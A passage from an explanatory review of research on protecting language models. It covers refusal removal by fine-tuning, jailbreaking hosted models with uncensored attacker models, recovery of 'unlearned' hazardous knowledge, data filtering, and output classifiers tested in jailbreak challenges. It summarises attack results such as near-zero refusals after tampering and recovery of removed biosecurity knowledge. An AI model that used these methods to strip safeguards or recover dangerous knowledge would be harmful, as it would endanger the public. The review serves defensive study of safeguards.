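Later work suggests that this shallowness comes from the usual training method and isn't inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses the words of unsafe answers at each position. Presenting the training examples in a different order raised the average suppression between tokens 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harm can still be detected in a model's internal state deep into a harmful answer, but that the signal is clear only at the special markers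 that normally open the model's turn. Inserting those markers partway through an answer can restore the refusal. Whoever runs the model has to insert them, so this helps developers of hosted models far more than developers of open-weight ones.

Other research looked for refusal inside the network. For each token, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a "direction" is a particular pattern across those numbers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified one direction in each chat model tested that largely controlled whether the model refused. Blocking that direction made the models answer harmful requests that they normally declined, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

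Refusal now seems to involve more than a single direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions in 2025 that can each control refusal, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those based on safety and those based on a lack of ability. Each kind had its own direction, but adding any of them had much the same effect, which suggests that they share a core and vary in style. Blocking a direction left other components of refusal in place.

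These revisions don't suggest that refusal is more deeply embedded in models. *Minionese* also describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

### Removing refusals from open weights

Panfilov and colleagues needed attacking models that would not refuse, so they removed the refusals from 22 open-weight models. They fine-tuned each one on at most about 1,500 harmful examples, plus some ordinary ones, using a single machine with eight data-centre chips. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, changed by at most 4 percentage points. Some models became up to 18 points worse at following detailed instructions. Larger models were easier to alter than smaller ones.

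Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *TAMPERBENCH*. They ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models and searched through many settings for each. Another model scored how fully and convincingly the altered models complied with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its MMLU-Pro score, because a compliant but incompetent model isn't much use to an attacker.

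For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93 under an attack that raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.83, so the larger model was not better protected. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, so a company that adapts a model for customer service may accidentally undo part of its safety training.

None of this depends on having another model of equal capability, because the attacker is changing the guarded model itself, which already has all the capability the attacker wants. Another model might help write training examples, but about 1,500 existing ones were enough for Panfilov and colleagues.

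### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing. This attacker could train the model much further but could not build one like it from scratch.

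The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while the model kept its scores on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers don't give a separate cost for this step, but it needed only mild adjustment of the training settings. The million-dollar budget was mainly for the harder task of making the model better at biology and hacking.

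On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the altered model scored above the human expert baseline. Some of the gain came from extra training in biology and web browsing, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of removing refusals.

| Area | Comparison | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | OpenAI's hosted model o3, without refusals | One point better on one test, worse on the others |
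| Biology, outside tests by SecureBio | o3 | About equal on average |
| Biology, outside tests by SecureBio | The open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528, with browsing | About 3–5 points better |
| Hacking | o3 | Never better, and no success in simulated networks without hints |

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss's biology results with those of two other open-weight models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. They had not fine-tuned the other two models, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could already do with them.

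A model reaches OpenAI's "High" risk threshold in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach this threshold. OpenAI released the weights because it judged that the model was not capable enough to be very dangerous, even though anyone with the skill could remove its refusals.

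This is a sensible way to decide, but the conclusion applies to one model at one time. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that better training data, better tools or more pre-training might have drawn out more capability. They also warn that a series of releases could add a lot of risk in total, even if each adds little. In July 2025, OpenAI was already treating one hosted model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Open-weight models have trailed hosted ones by less than a year on prominent tests, so the same exercise on a leading open-weight model today might well produce a different result.

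### Training a model to resist tampering

If fine-tuning removes refusals, a developer might train the model in advance to withstand fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed the best-known method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). During training, the software repeatedly simulates an attack on the current weights and checks how the attacked model behaves. It then adjusts the original weights to reduce

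λ × (harm after the simulated attack) + (loss of ordinary ability)

where λ sets how much ordinary ability the developer will give up for resistance.

TAR's strongest results were for a version that suppresses hazardous knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues attacked it with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most lasting hundreds of steps. On multiple-choice biosecurity questions, the attacked model averaged 35% correct, compared with 71% for the unprotected model and 25% for guessing.

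The refusal version was much less effective. Across five fine-tuning attacks, the protected model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. The protection also lowered the model's conversation quality score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined the knowledge version in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They repeated three attacks from the original TAR tests five times each, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed and one partly succeeded. In the repeats, the best run of each attack raised accuracy above 60%, close to that of the unprotected model.

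An average can hide this weakness, because an attacker can keep the best run and discard the rest. If an attack works one time in five, someone who tries it ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

TAR seemed to work largely by making the first steps of an attacker's training unstable. Any attack that got through those steps could still recover the knowledge. The protected model was also worse at harmless tasks. It often gave garbled answers to questions such as "What is microbiology?", and its score on school-level mathematics problems fell from 74% to 5%.

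Hossain and colleagues tested seven such defences in 2026, including TAR, on three models of about 8 billion parameters. None withstood full-strength attacks while preserving the model's usefulness. On a version of TAR its developers had released, the worst attack scored 0.12 lower than on the unprotected model, but the MMLU-Pro score had dropped from about 45% to 18% before any attack.

Some defences did help against a much weaker attack, a short training run in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. One of them, Booster, cut a Qwen model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 when its settings were tuned for this attack. This could help a company whose training data accidentally contains a little harmful material, but an attacker has no reason to keep the share of harmful examples that low.

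These tests mostly used fine-tuning, but someone who holds the weights can also interfere with a model while it runs. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested TAR and a newer defence, SEAM, against attacks that involve no further training. SEAM links harmful and ordinary abilities so that harmful fine-tuning ruins the whole model. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with harmful requests from three sets.

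| Protection | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 5–13% | 85–97% |
| SEAM | 0–2% | 73–96% |
| TAR | 4–29% | 26–62% |

The attack involved no training, so SEAM's penalty never took effect, and the knowledge was still in the model. TAR did better, though on one set it raised compliance before any attack. The figures count a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack succeeded, which makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it is. Kuo and colleagues found that ten well-chosen variants averaged about 85% of the full effect. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning alone is an incomplete standard for open-weight models.

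Newer defences are at least becoming more consistent. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) introduced one called BECON and compared it with RepNoise, an older method that Qi and colleagues had also broken by repeating attacks. Under one attack, RepNoise's harm score ranged from 10 to 46 across three random seeds, while BECON's stayed between 33 and 34. The averages were almost the same, but an attacker who can pick the best run would get a higher score against RepNoise. These results cover only three seeds and come from BECON's own developers, and TAR also looked strong in its developers' tests.

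### When the attacker can only talk to the model

Someone attacking a hosted model can usually only send it messages. Customers allowed to fine-tune it can weaken its refusals too, but the developer can inspect their training data and turn them away.

Panfilov and colleagues used the 22 open-weight models whose refusals they had removed to attack other models. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairings across 29 targets, including hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For each pairing they tried 50 harmful requests and counted a request as a success if any of up to about 25 attempts worked.

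For each target, success followed an S-shaped curve. It stayed low when the attacker was much weaker, climbed as the gap closed, and levelled off when the attacker was much stronger. The formula is

success = 1 / (1 + e^−(k × gap + b))

The gap compares the two models' MMLU-Pro scores on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. It is zero when the scores are equal and negative when the attacker is weaker. The number k sets how steep the curve is, and b sets how vulnerable the target is to an equally capable attacker. If the target scores 85% on MMLU-Pro, an attacker one unit behind scores about 68%, and an attacker two units behind scores about 43%.

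Panfilov and colleagues published k and b for 27 targets. Putting their values into the formula gives these success rates:

| Target | Equal attacker | One unit behind | Two units behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94% | 69% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82% | 47% | 14% |
| o3 | 67% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14% | 5% | 1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 2% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

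Equally capable attackers have a median success rate of 67% across the 27 targets, but the rate varies widely. The early Llama models resisted even much stronger attackers, which suggests that the amount and kind of safety training can matter as much as the capability gap between attacker and target. However, Llama 2's resistance came with a known tendency to refuse harmless requests, and later Llama models were easier to attack.

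The success rates at parity for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are rough estimates. The strongest attacker scored only about 62% on MMLU-Pro, well below either target, so these rates are extrapolated from a curve fitted to weaker attackers. For these two targets, the curve explains only about 30% of the variation in success.

MMLU-Pro is also only an indirect measure of attacking skill. Attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores in social sciences such as psychology, and less with their scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasion may be the underlying skill, but they haven't shown this. If they are right, a model could match its target in general capability and still be a much better or worse attacker. A better judge of the target's answers made little difference when the attacker could use all 25 attempts, because it helped select the best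 attempt but didn't improve the attempts themselves.

Panfilov and colleagues predict that human testers will become less effective as models surpass them. This is reassuring about people working alone, whose abilities stay roughly fixed, but much less so about people using rival models, which also improve. If open-weight models keep pace with hosted ones, the capability gap stays about the same however capable both become. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise developers to retest their existing systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open-weight model.

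### Ordinary users and other layers

A developer could reply that refusal training was meant for ordinary users, as one layer of protection among several, and was never meant to stop a determined expert. Qi and colleagues similarly distinguish average-case safety, which concerns what typical users do, from worst-case security, which concerns what any attacker can do.

Refusal training is still useful in hosted models, even though a persistent attacker can often get past it. The ordinary Llama model in Kuo and colleagues' tests complied with only 5–13% of harmful requests when nobody attacked it, so refusal training stops most people who simply ask. Someone who persists leaves failed attempts in the developer's logs, and may also have to get past a classifier that checks the answers. A 67% success rate over 25 attempts is much less useful to an attacker if the developer closes the account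 after the fifth.

The reply is much weaker for open-weight models, because the developer has no logs, accounts or classifiers to rely on. Users also don't need to know how to fine-tune a model. As Wallace and colleagues note, people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models, so a user only has to find and download one.

Qi and colleagues suggest making narrower promises, as manufacturers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for models would be more honest than a general claim of tamper resistance. But it would be less reassuring than a safe's rating, because everyone can use a single altered copy of a model.

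The developer of an open-weight model can still keep dangerous knowledge out of it, or test the model with its refusals removed and withhold the weights if it is too dangerous in that state. OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss. A month earlier, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) had found no public sign that the leading open-weight developers were testing their models thoroughly in this way.

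## Unlearning and filtered training data

Someone who removes an open-weight model's refusals can use whatever knowledge the model contains. Developers have therefore looked for ways to make a model with too little knowledge of a dangerous subject to help with it. They can try to remove the knowledge from a finished model (unlearning) or leave the subject out of the training data (filtering).

Two such models may give equally useless answers even if one still has the knowledge and the other never had it. An attacker only has to recover the knowledge in the first model, but has to find it elsewhere and supply it to the second.

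### WMDP and RMU

Much of this research measures knowledge with WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice test on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. The version that *Exploration Hacking* (2026) describes has 3,668 questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25% on average.

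To make the test safe to publish, experts wrote questions about knowledge that borders on hazardous knowledge and removed any they considered sensitive. They kept 122 of the removed biosecurity questions as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning, so the public score seems to be a reasonable proxy for the score on sensitive questions.

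The same paper proposed an unlearning method now known as RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). RMU fine-tunes a model on two collections of text, one about the subject to forget and one of ordinary text. At a chosen layer of the network, each piece of text produces a list of activations, which later layers use to work out the next token. RMU adjusts the weights to reduce

‖h(forget text) − c × u‖² + α × ‖h(ordinary text) − h₀(ordinary text)‖²

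Here h is the activations of the model in training, h₀ is those of the original model, and u is a fixed random direction. The constant c sets how far to push the activations, and α sets how much the ordinary text counts. The first term pushes the activations for the unwanted subject toward one meaningless pattern, which leaves little useful information for the later layers. The second term keeps the activations for everything else close to those of the original model.

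Li, Pan and colleagues tested an unlearning method called CUT, which pushes a model's activations away from those of a model told it is an expert and toward those of a model told it is a novice. On Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, CUT lowered the biosecurity score from 65.5% to 29.3% and the cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%. The score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but the model lost much of its introductory knowledge of virology and computer security.

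The researchers also looked for knowledge left in the model after unlearning. Simple classifiers trained to read the answers from the model's activations did only slightly better than guessing. An automated search for a prompt that would extract an answer succeeded in fewer than 50 steps on the original version of a 34-billion-parameter model, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. However, this search used only one question from each of the two subjects.

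### Testing whether the knowledge is still there

Neither check shows whether the facts are still in the weights. RMU scrambles activations, so a classifier that reads activations may find nothing even if the weights still hold the facts. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) point out that such classifiers fail on RMU models although people can still extract the information with the right prompts. They also cite Łucki et al. (2024), who showed that attacks that should fail if the information were gone, including a small amount of fine-tuning, succeeded against unlearned models.

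Fine-tuning on the forgotten subject is an ambiguous test, though, because it may teach the model the answers again. Deeb and Roger solved this by using facts that can't be inferred from one another. One of their datasets paired 785 events of the 20th century with their years. After unlearning them all, they retrained the model on 628 and tested it on the other 157. Since the year of one event can't be worked out from the year of an unrelated event, a model that had lost the other dates would still have to guess them. If it gets them right, the dates must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

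Retraining a model on some unlearned facts can bring back others because unlearning often seems to teach the model not to answer questions of a certain kind. Training it to answer some of these questions again leads it to answer the rest.

Deeb and Roger also give a strict definition of removal, under which a model has completely unlearned a fact only if its weights share no information, in the mathematical sense, with that fact. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights of a model that had completely unlearned the date should not differ in any predictable way.

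They tested three methods, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model: RMU, training the model to do worse on the unwanted text, and training it on wrong answers. When unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method and every kind of fact the model had learned in its first stage of training. The comparison is fair because they retrained the original model in the same way before measuring its accuracy.

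The 88% figure slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80%, the retrained model would have scored about 70%, recovering about 83% of the original's advantage over guessing. More aggressive unlearning didn't help much. Even when RMU reduced accuracy on other material to 25%, most of the dates were recoverable.

Deeb and Roger got a different result when they fine-tuned a model on random names and birthdays, then made it unlearn them. For two of the three unlearning methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the accuracy, close to what guessing would produce. Knowledge learned late in training may be easier to remove, so experiments that teach a model invented facts and then erase them can make unlearning look better than it is.

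The test can prove that a method hid knowledge rather than removing it, but passing the test doesn't prove removal. A method that hid each fact separately might pass, because uncovering some facts would not uncover the others.

Unlearned knowledge can also return without an attack. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the unlearning method RMU to lower the WMDP biosecurity score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a recent open-weight model, from 83.2% to 44.1%. After they fine-tuned it on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with the life-science material removed, the score rose to 78.3%. The new text can hardly have taught the model biosecurity, so the knowledge must have remained in the model after RMU.

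### Leaving the subject out

Filtering avoids this problem if the filter catches nearly everything. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they removed text related to the WMDP biosecurity questions from the training data.

The filter worked in two stages. The first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list, and a small classifier then selected which of these to remove. More than 90% of documents skipped the classifier, so it added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. A stricter version removed every document flagged in the first stage, about 8% of the main training text. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated knowledge.

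O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had removed, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best protection added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid the added protection but did not improve the filtered models' biosecurity scores.

This is a large improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They think the real obstacle may be getting good training text. Their attack used 24,453 documents that came with WMDP, but someone with a dangerous aim would have to collect more sensitive material, which could take expert help and tens of thousands of dollars.

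They also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biosecurity questions, so they used versions of the test that make such tricks harder. On the original test, a model that knew nothing about biosecurity but was good at taking tests should score well above the 25% expected from guessing, so a score of 29% after unlearning may partly reflect confusion rather than ignorance.

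Filtering does not stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models answered well when given a scientific abstract along with each question. Circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's activations on the unwanted subject much as RMU does, prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

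The test was easy, because its questions were chosen so that a non-expert could answer them trivially after reading the abstract. It shows that a filtered model can still answer questions from text it is given, but not that it can learn a whole unfamiliar field from its prompt and apply it as well as a model that learned the field in training.

Filtering also works better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were sometimes easier to push into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on scientific procedures because they depend on precise facts found in only a small share of documents, while being rude requires no such facts.

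### Copying a model without its hidden knowledge

Filtering requires a developer to retrain the model from scratch. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) describes a method that takes less compute, which grew out of an experiment on how little a model's answers reveal about what it knows.

In one experiment, researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical, even on Korean text. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only one. Finally, they taught all three models Korean. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, although all three had behaved almost identically beforehand.

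Researchers call this kind of imitation distillation, and the result suggests a way to repair weak unlearning. The developer suppresses the knowledge with an ordinary method such as RMU, then distils the suppressed model into a new one. The new model learns only from the old model's outputs, so it doesn't pick up knowledge that remains in the old model's weights but is absent from those outputs.

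Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and then repairing it by distillation:

starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

If α is 0, the weights don't change, and if α and β are both 1, they are completely random. A larger α makes the knowledge harder to relearn, but the model needs more training to repair it. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. The method used 60–80% of the computing that retraining would, and Lee and colleagues labeled only 0.01% of the training data.

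Those figures come from very small models trained to unlearn Korean or multiplication. On WMDP, with a 2-billion-parameter model, the method slowed relearning, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this result to insufficient training, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on. A large developer could afford far more, and for the many developers that already distil their models to make them cheaper to run, unlearning first would add little cost.

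### Confining knowledge to parts that can be removed

A filter also has to recognise the unwanted text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that O'Brien and colleagues' filter had a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it flagged was not unwanted text. A less aggressive filter would miss more. Shilov and colleagues instead keep the text in the training data but control which parameters it updates, then delete those parameters.

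SGTM (Selective Gradient Masking) reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. Training on text labelled as that subject changes only the reserved part. During training on text labelled as harmless, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. Text without a clear label can change any part of the model. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

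Some of the unlabelled text contains the unwanted subject, but once the reserved part of the model has begun to specialise, this text mostly changes that part too. In one experiment, a model was supposed to forget Spanish, but 144 million tokens of Spanish were unlabelled. The rest of the model learned only as much from them as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million tokens. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

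Shilov and colleagues then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. The table shows how much biology text they needed to restore the model to the level of one trained on all of Wikipedia.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
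| SGTM | 92 million |

The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion). Undoing SGTM or the stricter filter therefore took about two-thirds as much biology text as the ordinary model had been trained on, while undoing RMU took about a tenth as much. This would be expected if RMU had left most of the knowledge in the model and the other methods had kept it out. However, SGTM slowed the learning of everything else by about 5–6%.

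A removable part also lets a developer offer two versions of a model, one with the knowledge for approved users and one without it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues extended this to several subjects in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). Their method, GRAM, gives each subject its own module, which the developer can switch on or off. One training run could then replace five separate runs on differently filtered data. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module had much the same effect as filtering. But the researchers allowed the attacker only about half a million tokens for relearning, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method resists a determined attacker.

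SGTM and GRAM must be applied while a model is first being trained on the subject, but Jin and colleagues designed REX for models already trained on it. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts and a router that picks a few of them for each token. It adds new experts, trains the model to use them for the unwanted subject, and then deletes them. On Qwen3.5, deleting the new experts lowered the WMDP biosecurity score from 80.8% to 32.4%, while the MMLU score fell from 80.1% to 77.2%.

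Jin and colleagues also report that the removal lasts. After the same fine-tuning that brought the RMU model back to 78.3%, the REX model scored only 42.8%. But the two models were tested differently. The researchers fine-tuned the full REX model with the new experts still attached, so that those experts could absorb anything related to the subject, then deleted them. A developer can do this before releasing a model, but an outsider who downloads the model gets a version without those experts, so any fine-tuning changes the parameters that remain.

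Deleting the experts may also remove less than the headline result suggests. On another model, Intern-S2, it lowered the score only from 79.4% to 64.3%. Jin and colleagues then applied RMU to the remaining parameters, which lowered it to 29.6%. RMU therefore produced most of the reduction on that model, but its effects tend not to last, and fine-tuning raised the score to 55.0%.

### Larger models and missing facts

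Most of these experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, so it matters whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which loses less useful text.

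Filtering became more effective as models got larger. Their largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. On two medical exams, the token-filtered model scored about the same as guessing. Roland and colleagues likewise found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with model size, up to 5 billion parameters.

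The factor of 7,000 measures how far behind the filtered model was, not how hard it would be to undo the filtering. Rathi and Radford found filtering about ten times as robust to fine-tuning attacks as a leading unlearning method.

These trends are evidence against the worry that a larger model will work out what the filter removed. If larger models could easily infer it from related text, the gap should shrink with size. But the largest of these models is far too small to reason the way leading models do, and predicting medical text is a different task from solving a problem that requires medical knowledge.

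How much a model can infer probably depends on the kind of knowledge. A capable model that has never seen the solution to an equation can work it out, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday. For this reason, Deeb and Roger restrict their definition of removal to facts that nobody could realistically guess. A lot of practical knowledge is somewhere in between. A model might use general science to narrow a question down to a few possibilities, but someone would have to do an experiment to find out which is right. Filtering should protect the experimental results much better than the reasoning that leads up to them.

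Models can also learn from small amounts of text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from the occasional French phrase in them. Shilov and colleagues worry that this problem grows with model size. They cite research finding that the number of deliberately planted documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew, so a larger model with more training data might need a more accurate filter. Rathi and Radford are more optimistic because they found even a poor classifier works well if the developer sets it to remove more text and trains for long enough. Neither group has tested this on a model close in size to the largest ones.

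*DETER* (2026), which proposes another way to suppress a subject during the first stage of training, notes that Rathi and Radford's filtering became less effective when they started it later. A developer who has already trained a model on unfiltered data therefore can't get the full benefit by filtering from then on.

Large developers including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have said that they filter their training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that, as of August 2025, none had explained precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked. Filtering is also the usual safeguard for models of proteins and genomes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the results from language models apply there.

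### When a rival model has the knowledge

A little fine-tuning brings back knowledge removed by ordinary unlearning, so an attacker doesn't need a rival model. If the knowledge was instead filtered out of the training data, the attacker has to get it from somewhere else, and a rival model may be the easiest source.

A rival model that is just as good at mathematics and programming can't supply the missing knowledge if its developer filtered out the same subject, while a weaker model trained on that subject may be enough. The protection from filtering therefore depends on what every other developer does. If several developers leave a subject out and one releases an open-weight model trained on it, anyone can use that model to supply the missing knowledge to the others.

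A model of equal capability can undo filtering by writing an explanation for the attacker to put in the filtered model's prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment with abstracts suggests that this would work for single facts, though probably less well for a whole field. The model can also write text for fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues thought the cost of collecting good material was the obstacle most likely to stop an attacker, and generated text could remove it.

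There is little direct evidence on how well such text would work. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biosecurity documents with false information, hoping to make their models more resistant. The false text often raised the models' test scores instead, perhaps because the models learned to recognise likely answers without learning any biology. An attacker's synthetic text might raise test scores in the same misleading way.

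An attacker with a rival model that will provide the filtered information may have no reason to use the filtered model. Combining the two makes sense mainly if the filtered model is better at something else the attacker needs, such as long chains of reasoning or writing software.

A similar argument applies to the internet. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a model can find dangerous information with a search tool, a person could find it too, so the model may add little. But a model can also explain a difficult paper to someone who couldn't have understood it alone. The argument still suggests that filtering is most valuable for knowledge that is hard to find and that no freely available model has. Filtering loses value once the knowledge becomes easy to find or a freely available model has it, and the developer can't prevent either.

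A hosted model's ability to use supplied information can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could connect a filtered model to a specialist database only for trusted users. Other users could still paste in their own material, but the developer can check the model's inputs and outputs.

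## Output classifiers on hosted models

An output classifier checks a hosted model's answers on the developer's servers and blocks harmful ones. It may be a separate language model or a small calculation on the hosted model's activations. In 2026 a researcher publicised a way to get Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to continue despite its refusals. A company spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this didn't disable the classifiers, because they run separately from the model.

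### From written rules to a working classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds these classifiers. The developer first writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of school chemistry and blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals. The list of permitted subjects limits how much harmless material the classifier learns to block.

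A model without refusal training then writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to each. Software produces more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known attacks. The developer adds ordinary harmless conversations and fine-tunes two language models on the full set.

One of these models, the input classifier, reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the guarded model writes it, and after each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If an estimate passes a threshold, the server stops the answer. The user has already seen the earlier words, and the server can't resume an answer it has cut off, so what counts is the highest estimate so far:

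risk(t) = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ)

If the threshold is 0.8 and the estimates run 0.02, 0.10, 0.85 and 0.30, the answer stops at the third token. Because one estimate above the threshold is enough to stop an answer, a long harmless answer has many chances to trigger a false alarm.

### Two months of testing and a public challenge

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave participants ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a subject. The 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, as estimated from usage logs. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. The best report answered five questions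 in detail similar to an unguarded model's.

Universal jailbreaks are the focus because making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because a strategy that works at one step will probably work at the others. The argument applies to novices who need help throughout, but not to an expert who is stuck at a single step and needs only one answer.

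The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so its resistance is weak evidence about any classifier a company could sell. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version on the chemical-weapons rules. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), this version cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised computing costs by 23.7%. Refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant.

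Classifiers also reduced harmful answers far more than refusal training did in a replay of prompts from the human tests. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts. This rate was probably low because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the safeguards. Refusal training lowered the rate only to 14%. Adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

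In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline universal one. The 339 participants spent a total of about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. The classifiers stayed unchanged throughout, and participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough to count. The grader compared each answer with one from an unguarded model, and a real attacker who had such a model would already have the answers.

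### Reading both sides of the conversation

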